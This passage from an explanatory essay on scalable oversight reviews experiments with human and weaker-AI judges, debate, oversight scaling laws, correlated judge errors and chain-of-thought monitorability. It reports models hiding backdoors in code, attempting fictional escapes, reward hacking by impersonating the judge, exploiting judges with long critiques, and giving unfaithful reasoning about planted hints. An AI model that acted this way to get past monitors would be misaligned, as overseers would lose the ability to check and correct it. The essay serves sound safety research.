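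The form of help matters in other experiments too. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers in random order. On a lie-detection test, when the model's top answer was wrong but another option was right, people who chose one of the options picked the right one only 11% of the time. When people judged detailed plans for unsafe actions, they were right 89.7% of the time without help, and 81.2% or 84.9% with the two kinds of help tested.

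Breaking a question into smaller ones can also fail because the smaller ones leave out what matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answer the parts it was sure of and leave the rest to people. This seemed to help with reading comprehension but not at all with detecting deception. For one kind of conversation, the model had written questions about the surface topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every part correctly and still miss the deception. Each test had so few questions that the size of these effects is very uncertain.

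### Harder questions and newer advisers

If checking fails as the capability gap grows, experiments should show it when they vary the difficulty of the questions or the strength of the adviser. Xu and colleagues come closest to varying difficulty, because they compared people and GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions. The figures for people are based on majority votes.

| Test | People | AI | AI's lead (points) |
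|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (suspicious conversations) | 83.3% | 81.7% | −1.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short facts) | 81.7% | 98.3% | 16.6 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 8.4 |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 17.3 |
| QuALITY (long passages) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 19.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 23.9 |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by AI agents) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 15.6 |
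| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 31.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 6.8 |

The AI's lead over people was widest on reasoning problems that people found hard and the AI could often solve, and narrow on questions that both usually got wrong, so it didn't grow steadily with difficulty. On the expert questions, people who deferred to the AI would have been right less than a fifth of the time. The tests also differ in subject and format, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

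Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed staff and students at a German university who could use ChatGPT on four increasingly hard mathematics problems. They report that accuracy fell from 95.2% to 47.8% across the problems, and conclude that the difficulty has moved from finding solutions to verifying them. The data can't support this conclusion. The survey's three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, with no control group and no statistical tests. Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, and people make more mistakes on harder problems with or without it. The accuracy figures for the first three problems correspond to whole numbers of people out of 21 and the figure for the last to 11 out of 23, so they may not describe the same group.

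Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer AI model as the adviser in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technical developments that few of them knew much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

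Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers also tested a single consultant, which they told to defend the false claim half the time. With the consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance, but judges became more confident.

These results are weaker evidence for debate than they first appear. The percentages imply that 53 of the 92 people who judged debates were right afterwards, and people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The group's accuracy before the debates was also well below 50%, so some of the gain might have come from people who guessed wrong and then guessed again. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy, while letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Confidence was somewhat useful as a filter, since judgements rated at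 85 or more out of 100 for confidence were right 75% of the time, but these made up only 28% of all judgements.

Carro and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the debaters, so their experiment can't show whether debate would help more or less if the debaters were stronger. Judges who were less confident at first seemed to gain slightly more from the debate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The consultant was assigned a side, so the comparison again leaves out the adviser people would normally use, one that picks its own answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than plain advice from a modern model that picks its own answer.

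### Questions with known answers

Researchers need the right answer to score a judge, so these experiments can only use questions that somebody can already answer. They can't test what happens when nobody can check the adviser. In Jain and colleagues' study, careful human raters supplied the answers, so an AI that correctly noticed something they had missed would have been marked down. The questions were also mostly short, whereas judging a strategy or a large piece of software requires checking that its parts work together.

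Most of the judges were members of the public recruited online. Specialists would probably catch more errors, as the two best people in Recchia's unaided group suggest. But the model's wrong answers in that study were ordinary mistakes, not errors designed to escape notice. The AI advisers ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and the best models now make fewer mistakes than any of them.

The choice of questions hides some of that progress. Shi and colleagues needed errors for people to correct, so from more than forty sets of questions they kept only those on which their screening models scored below 70%. Models were already nearly perfect on many of the sets they dropped. Xu and colleagues left the short factual questions out of their tests of combined judgement for the same reason. GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of those questions correctly, so a person checking its answers would have needed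 a *d*/*f* ratio of about 58 to improve on accepting them all.

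## Experiments in which weaker AI models judge stronger ones

Experiments with people rarely show how checking changes as the capability gap grows, because human judges are slow and expensive, and researchers can't make a person slightly more capable and repeat the test. Researchers therefore often use a weak AI model as the judge. They can set the gap by choosing the models, repeat the test thousands of times and plot the judge's success against the gap. In a study of debate, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from AI models.

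### Rating the overseer and the adversary

The most detailed curves come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", an adversary that tries to get past it. Each model plays both roles and has a separate rating for each, because it may be better at deceiving than at spotting deception. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players matters. If the adversary's rating is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

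1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of games against an opponent with the same rating, 9% when it is 400 points behind, and about 1% when it is 800 points behind.

To see how these ratings depend on general ability, Engels and colleagues plotted them against scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They expected ratings to be equally low for models too weak to understand a game, then rise with general ability, and level off once models play so well that more ability can't help.

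A simple counting game fitted this pattern. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, so a model that has learned this strategy cannot get any better at the game.

The slope is how many rating points a player gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. The overseer and the adversary have different slopes, which Engels and colleagues measured in four games meant to resemble real oversight.

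In the game Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them by talking and voting. Both sides played better as the models' general ability increased, but the villagers, who are the overseers, improved faster.

In Debate, the debaters are the adversaries and the judge is the overseer. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues expected the second result, since a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. Each of the four question sets had only 20 questions, and in one set neither the judges' nor the debaters' capability made much difference.

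In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a harmful change in a program and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one. The adversary started at a disadvantage, but its performance rose much faster with model capability than the overseer's did. This was because stronger models were more likely to produce a change that worked at all. The changes they hid were no harder to spot, so the adversary's gains should slow once every model can produce a working change.

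In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while an overseer tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides who won. More capable models were better at overseeing but barely better at escaping, perhaps because the escaping models all used similar strategies. The narrator's repetition may also have affected the results, since the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the games as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

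### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too large for one overseer, developers could use a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on up to the model they are worried about. This makes the gap at each step smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every step.

The table uses the formula from Engels and colleagues, with a general gap of 800 points and a slope of 1 for both sides. When the overseer and adversary have equal general ability, their ratings are equal in the even game, and the overseer's rating is 400 points higher in the other.

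| Steps in the chain | Gap at each step | Success, even game | Success, overseer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% |

With four steps, the overseer wins each step 24% of the time in the even game and 76% of the time in the favourable one. Chaining therefore helps only if the game favours the overseer enough to make each short step fairly safe. Even then, a chain can have too many steps, because each one adds another chance to fail.

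The best number of steps also depends on how quickly the overseer and the adversary improve with general ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer improves faster, so later steps, between stronger models, are safer, and the best chain gets longer as the capability gap grows. In Backdoor Code, later steps favour the adversary. Two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and at larger gaps a single overseer does better than any chain.

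With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's lead is misleading. Its judge would be right half the time by guessing, so 51.7% is barely better than chance, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

These estimates also assume that the steps fail independently and that a model that passes one step can be trusted at the next. If a deceptive model got through an early step, it could approve everything after it.

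### Whether the decline is gradual

On these curves, oversight weakens gradually, at a rate that depends on the task. An overseer's win rate falls from 90% to 10% as the adversary gains about 760 rating points in the game. The adversary needs about 760 more points of general ability to make that gain if its slope is 1, and about 380 if its slope is 2. If the slope is zero, as it roughly was in Debate, more general ability doesn't lower the overseer's win rate.

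However, the method partly guarantees this smoothness, because the Elo formula always gives an S-shaped curve and Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings. They used at most 14 models, too few to distinguish a sudden jump at some level of ability from ordinary scatter. Those models' Arena scores ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the success rates at a gap of 400 points are extrapolations.

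If the decline is gradual, crossing the verification threshold does little harm at first, because checking and deferring are about equally accurate near it. Where one failure would be a disaster, the overseer becomes inadequate much earlier. Engels and colleagues cite a US safety goal for nuclear reactors, which is to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. To lose only one game in 10,000, an overseer needs a lead of 1,600 rating points. With a lead of 1,200, it still wins 99.9% of games but loses ten times as often, so it could fall below a strict standard while still appearing far stronger than the adversary.

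The games also differ greatly from real oversight. The adversaries played a role assigned by a prompt, and no people acted as judges. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which isn't quite the same as ability. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far behind current models.

### Debates with a weaker judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had already tested debate on nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultants were again assigned the answers they argued for, which makes consultancy easy to beat.

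Debate compared less favourably with letting judges answer alone. It clearly helped when the questions were about an article that only the debaters could read, although judges did better still if they read the article themselves. When judges and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. Most of the benefit seems to have come from giving judges information they lacked rather than from making up for weaker reasoning.

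Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions without an article, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges who heard only the adviser found it equally convincing when it was wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. With an adviser this accurate, the ratio *d*/*f* must exceed about 5 for checking to help. On these questions, the strongest judge was about as accurate with debate as with a single adviser, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

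*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results with newer models. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged the solution. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment. In three of five pairings, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions these judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before, so *d* rose while *f* hardly changed.

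One of the successful judges, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it judged solved 62.5%. A judge can test a specific objection, such as a claim that a program fails on a particular input, without being able to write the program.

In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly stopped doing its own checking once it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Because both pairings had both problems, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

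The successful judges scored within three points of the critic. They probably did better than someone who accepted every solution, because the proposers solved only 60–74% of the problems, while the same models correctly judged 76–91% of solutions. But someone who always followed the critic might have done just as well, so it is unclear how much the judges' own checking added. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

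Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that they gave people.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

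Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma and people were statistically significant. The weakest AI judge ended up no more accurate than chance, while people, who had known least at the start, improved. This doesn't show that people are better judges of debate, because the AI models already knew most of the answers, which left more room than people had for false arguments to lower their accuracy and less room for true ones to raise it. But the result does make weak models doubtful substitutes for people, since debate lowered the weakest model's accuracy and raised people's.

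Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a false belief about the general topic, to imitate people who start out misinformed. Given this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. A model told to believe something may have no reason to change its mind, so this result may be weak evidence of how people with real misconceptions would respond.

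### Advisers that learn to exploit the judge

None of these experiments trained the adviser against the judge. An adviser rewarded for convincing a particular judge can learn that judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, rewarding it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

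As training went on, the judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which may matter more, because nobody can tell when to stop training if the correct answers are unknown. A deliberately weakened judge became unreliable sooner, but letting the solver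 reply to the critic made up for most of the difference.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic also exploited the judge by writing at great length, and it won almost every time. The successful runs limited critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

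So the verification threshold depends on both the adviser's general ability and what it has learned about its judge. The curves from Engels and colleagues leave out the second factor. The judge and the solver in this experiment were also closely related models, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the gap between people and a far more capable AI might cause different kinds of failure.

### Errors that the judge and the adviser share

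An AI judge is likely to miss mistakes it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

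Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against those of another model, the judge. This method overrated models weaker than the judge and underrated stronger ones. It marks a right answer wrong whenever the judge gets the question wrong, so it rejects more right answers as the adviser improves. A judge that reads the adviser's reasons might do better.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges also favour models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

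Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much damage shared errors do. If two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the adviser and the judge each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims, so the judge catches 90% of those the adviser accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%, and the judge catches only 58%. The judge's overall error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the judge alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

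Choosing a judge from another company's family of models helps only modestly. In one of the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. In the example above, a more accurate judge would help more than a moderately different one. The lower correlation would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both models' error rates would reduce them to 2.0%.

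Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

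Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagreed about many of the sentences. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a different panel, in which ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels that mix model families also do worse than they would if their errors were independent.

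Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlap less with an AI model's errors than another model's do. People may therefore be more useful judges than their accuracy suggests, and an experiment that replaces a person with an equally accurate model could underestimate how many of the adviser's mistakes the person would catch.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors when nobody knows the right answer. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset and method. It can't detect the error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are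 as consistent as correct ones. A model trained to be consistent will make nearly all its mistakes this way.

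## Whether an AI's stated reasoning can be read and relied on

A checker who can't test an AI's answer directly has to judge it by the reasons the AI gives. Those reasons are useful only if they are legible, meaning the checker can follow them well enough to notice a mistake. For many kinds of advice, they must also be faithful, meaning they are the reasoning that produced the answer.

Stated reasoning can be readable without reflecting how a decision was made, or the reverse. A manager who rejects an applicant out of personal dislike can write a clear letter about the applicant's lack of experience. The applicant could confirm every sentence of the letter and still not know the real reason. A doctor's private shorthand, by contrast, may record exactly how she reached a diagnosis but mean nothing to her patient.

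### Why models write out their reasoning

Current models write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to the notes people make while working through a hard maths problem. Nearly all leading models use a design called a transformer, in which information passes up through a stack of layers and the model picks the next word at the top. That word then goes back in at the bottom to start the next pass. Each pass allows only a limited number of steps in sequence, so models need the written words to carry out longer calculations.

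*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), signed by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, sees an opportunity in models' written reasoning. It argues that on hard enough tasks a model must use the text as working memory, and that people can usually understand the text because the model learned to write from human language. On easier tasks a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, so the text is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. Even on hard tasks the text is incomplete, since some of the reasoning can happen inside the model's layers without being written down.

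A model's stated reasoning is also more trustworthy if developers don't grade it. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that OpenAI rewards its models for results and tries not to supervise the reasoning behind them, so training doesn't directly reward a model for hiding anything in its reasoning. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". If a developer penalised every mention of guessing, the model might stop guessing, or it might keep guessing without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues warn that training final answers to please people may also change the reasoning indirectly, because much the same network produces both.

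### How often the text reveals what shaped an answer

Nobody can observe everything that goes into an answer, so researchers usually test faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way, using hints. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

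At these rates, the absence of any mention of a hint is evidence, but not proof, that no hint influenced the answer. Suppose hints influence 20% of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint that had no influence. If the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the chance that one influenced the answer falls from 20% to about 7% at the average rate, 13% for the model that mentions influential hints least often, and 2.5% for the model that mentions them most often.

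The rates also depend on the scoring method. With Claude Sonnet as the judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0%. A second, two-stage method gave 94.7% and 71.9%, widening the gap from about four points to about 23. The test also mostly measures whether a model habitually mentions hints, because a model can copy a hint without writing anything down. Written reasoning may be more revealing on problems that are too hard for the model to solve without it.

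OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports broader tests in which a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted influence had changed its answer or which steps it had used to solve a problem. Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. This fits an earlier finding in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that longer reasoning is more informative.

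When Astra wrote at greater length, the gap largely closed on several tests. It remained on two others because a planted influence shifted Astra's answers while Astra wrote a rationale that looked independent of it. On one of these, a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. A user who saw only the final answers would therefore have been better informed by Astra than by Sol, even though Astra's reasoning revealed less.

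### Shorthand and missing steps

The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra for OpenAI, could generally understand the model's raw reasoning. But Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more unclear phrases. The institute expected only some of these phrases to make sense in context.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads such reasoning for a living and describes something closer to a private vocabulary. According to Techno 之王's *人类，越来越难理解AI* (2026), an account of a podcast interview, words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" become much more frequent as training goes on. Schoen estimates that they have roughly their English meaning a third of the time and are too vague to interpret the rest of the time. He attributes this to the lack of any pressure in training to keep the text in standard English. This is one reader's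 impression of a few odd words, so it doesn't show how much of the reasoning is unreadable.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Reasoning with full coverage can still be unfaithful, because a model can write a complete argument after settling on its answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used similar scores to measure the effect of training a model to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run. They trained GPT-OSS-120B this way and had another model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4, combining the two scores.

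| Questions | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The losses were small, and further training partly reversed them. Anwar and colleagues rewarded each piece of reasoning by how much more predictable it made the output that followed, compared with other reasoning on the same question. This recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond, 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, while keeping 72% to 82% of the reduction in length. Reasoning that only stated the answer could also earn this reward, but coverage improved too.

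A capable model may overestimate what people can follow when it judges whether reasoning is readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can seem coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong reader can fill in. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests readability more directly by cutting the reasoning off before the end and asking both the model that wrote it and other models to predict the answer. If the writer could do this and equally capable models couldn't, that would suggest the reasoning was in a notation private to the writer.

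### Solutions written for a weaker reader

Developers can also leave a model's rough working alone and train it to write a separate solution for someone else to check. The best-known attempt, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), came before today's reasoning models. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths, rewarding only correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

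The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the checker, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, while the large model practised two roles. In the helpful role it tried to convince the checker of right answers, and in the deceptive role it tried to convince the checker of wrong ones. After several rounds, the large model solved far more problems than it had before any of this training, and people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as its original ones. A pilot study found that the deceptive solutions became harder for people to catch, but Kirchner and colleagues say the study had design flaws.

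Training worked when building the checker took between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to build the large model. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the large model ended up both weak and hard to follow. A checker as large as the model it judged didn't work either, perhaps because the model playing the deceptive role could anticipate the checker's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor settings caused these failures, but the results suggest that a reader can be too weak for this method to help.

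The legible model was also less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that about 60% of problems were solved with the checkable method and 80% with training for correctness alone. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −*K*, and that people can check the legible solutions perfectly. They gain 0.6 per problem on average, while someone who accepts the other model's answers unread gains 0.8 − 0.2*K*. The legible model is better whenever *K* is above 1, meaning a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Imperfect checking would raise that threshold.

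Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They used small, old models and ran no tests with people, so they haven't shown that the translations are easier for a person to check. Both projects also needed the right answers during training. For advice that nobody can score, developers would have to hope that models trained on problems with known answers still write checkable solutions.

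### Why the loss could be abrupt

In Engels and colleagues' games, overseers did gradually worse as their adversaries became more capable. But readable reasoning could disappear even if the capability gap stayed the same, because it depends on how developers build and train a model as well as on how capable the model is.

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes a design, the continuous-thought model, that would remove written reasoning. After each pass, the model feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. These numbers have no inherent meaning in words. A company could replace a model that writes out pages of reasoning with one of this kind that scores about the same, and anyone who had relied on the written reasoning would have nothing to read.

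Less drastic changes, such as increasing how many steps a model can do in one pass, also reduce how much reasoning it must write down. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps in sequence and a model can do 100 in one pass. It needs ten passes, so it must write down at least nine intermediate results. If it could do 200 steps per pass, it would need to write down only four, and at 1,000 it would need none.

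This is why reports about Astra's design alarmed safety researchers. Hashim describes a report that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything and makes smaller, cheaper models more capable. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on long problems.

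But depth limits the number of steps, not how much a model achieves with them. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition maths problems without letting them write any reasoning, and measured difficulty by how long people need to solve each problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, and Astra had the same rate on problems that take 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

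Astra is only a partial example, since it was also more capable than Sol and its reasoning was still mostly readable. Pachocki describes a gradual loss, with OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes: models do more without words, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. A sudden and complete loss in a leading model is therefore still a prediction, though a single design decision could cause it.

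Researchers might recover some of the reasoning that such a model doesn't write down. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports finding meaningful reasoning steps in the internal numbers of continuous-thought models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A checker would then depend on the researchers' tools to interpret those numbers correctly.

A checker can see when an AI's stated reasoning is missing, but may not notice when it no longer reflects how the AI reached its answer. If developers began rewarding reasoning for looking sensible, this could happen within one round of training, and the reasoning could still read as well as before.

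### When the AI's real reasoning doesn't matter

A correct argument is correct however the AI came by it, which is a good reply to much of this worry. Kirchner and colleagues themselves point out that a legible solution lets people check the answer while ignoring how the model reasoned. Kim and Lee's translator relies on this, since the text it produces isn't the solver's own working and doesn't need to be.

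The reply works when the stated reasons are enough to establish the conclusion. If an AI guesses the factors of a number and then shows the multiplication, the guess does no harm. The same is true of a mathematical proof, a tax calculation from agreed figures, or a quotation that the reader can look up. Legibility is enough for such advice if the argument is short or sturdy enough to check and uses concepts the checker has. Even a continuous-thought model could give such advice safely if it wrote out a full argument afterwards.

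Checking an AI's stated reasons is not enough when the AI gives only those that support its conclusion. Suppose there are ten good reasons to buy a certain house and ten good reasons not to, and an AI that recommends buying lists five of the reasons in favour. The buyer can confirm all five without learning how the other fifteen compare. If the stated reasoning faithfully reflected how the AI reached its recommendation, the buyer could at least see whether it had considered a drawback such as damp, and what had decided the matter. Otherwise the buyer has to think of the missing reasons unaided, and may have wanted an adviser for that very purpose.

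Faithfulness also matters when people treat the AI as a second opinion. Suppose a patient choosing between two diagnoses picks the right one 60% of the time, while an AI working independently is right 90% of the time. If the two agree, the diagnosis is about 93% likely to be right. But if the AI agrees only because the patient mentioned that diagnosis first, the figure is still 60%. The AI's explanation could list the same accurate facts about the symptoms in both cases, so checking those facts wouldn't tell the patient which figure applies.

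## When the AI understands a field better than people do: theory, chess and Go

An AI that agrees with a patient only because the patient named a diagnosis first is useless as a second opinion. Its advice could become useless in the same way on every question if it learned to give whatever answer its trainers would have reached. This would matter most where the AI knows more than its trainers, because its answers would leave out whatever they had missed.

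In 2020 Paul Christiano used the term "inaccessible information" for things an AI has worked out but people can't make it report. If a model predicts what Alice will say next, developers can test it by waiting for her to speak. The model may predict well because it has worked out what she is thinking. But nobody can observe her thoughts to check the model's claims about them, and training it to predict her words doesn't teach it to describe her thoughts truthfully. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical case in which people who have never heard of Newton's laws train a model on a few hundred days of the planets' positions. They would get accurate forecasts without learning any physics.

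Forecasts are often enough, but someone who asks whether their savings are safe wants to know more than what their next bank statement will show.

### The guarded diamond

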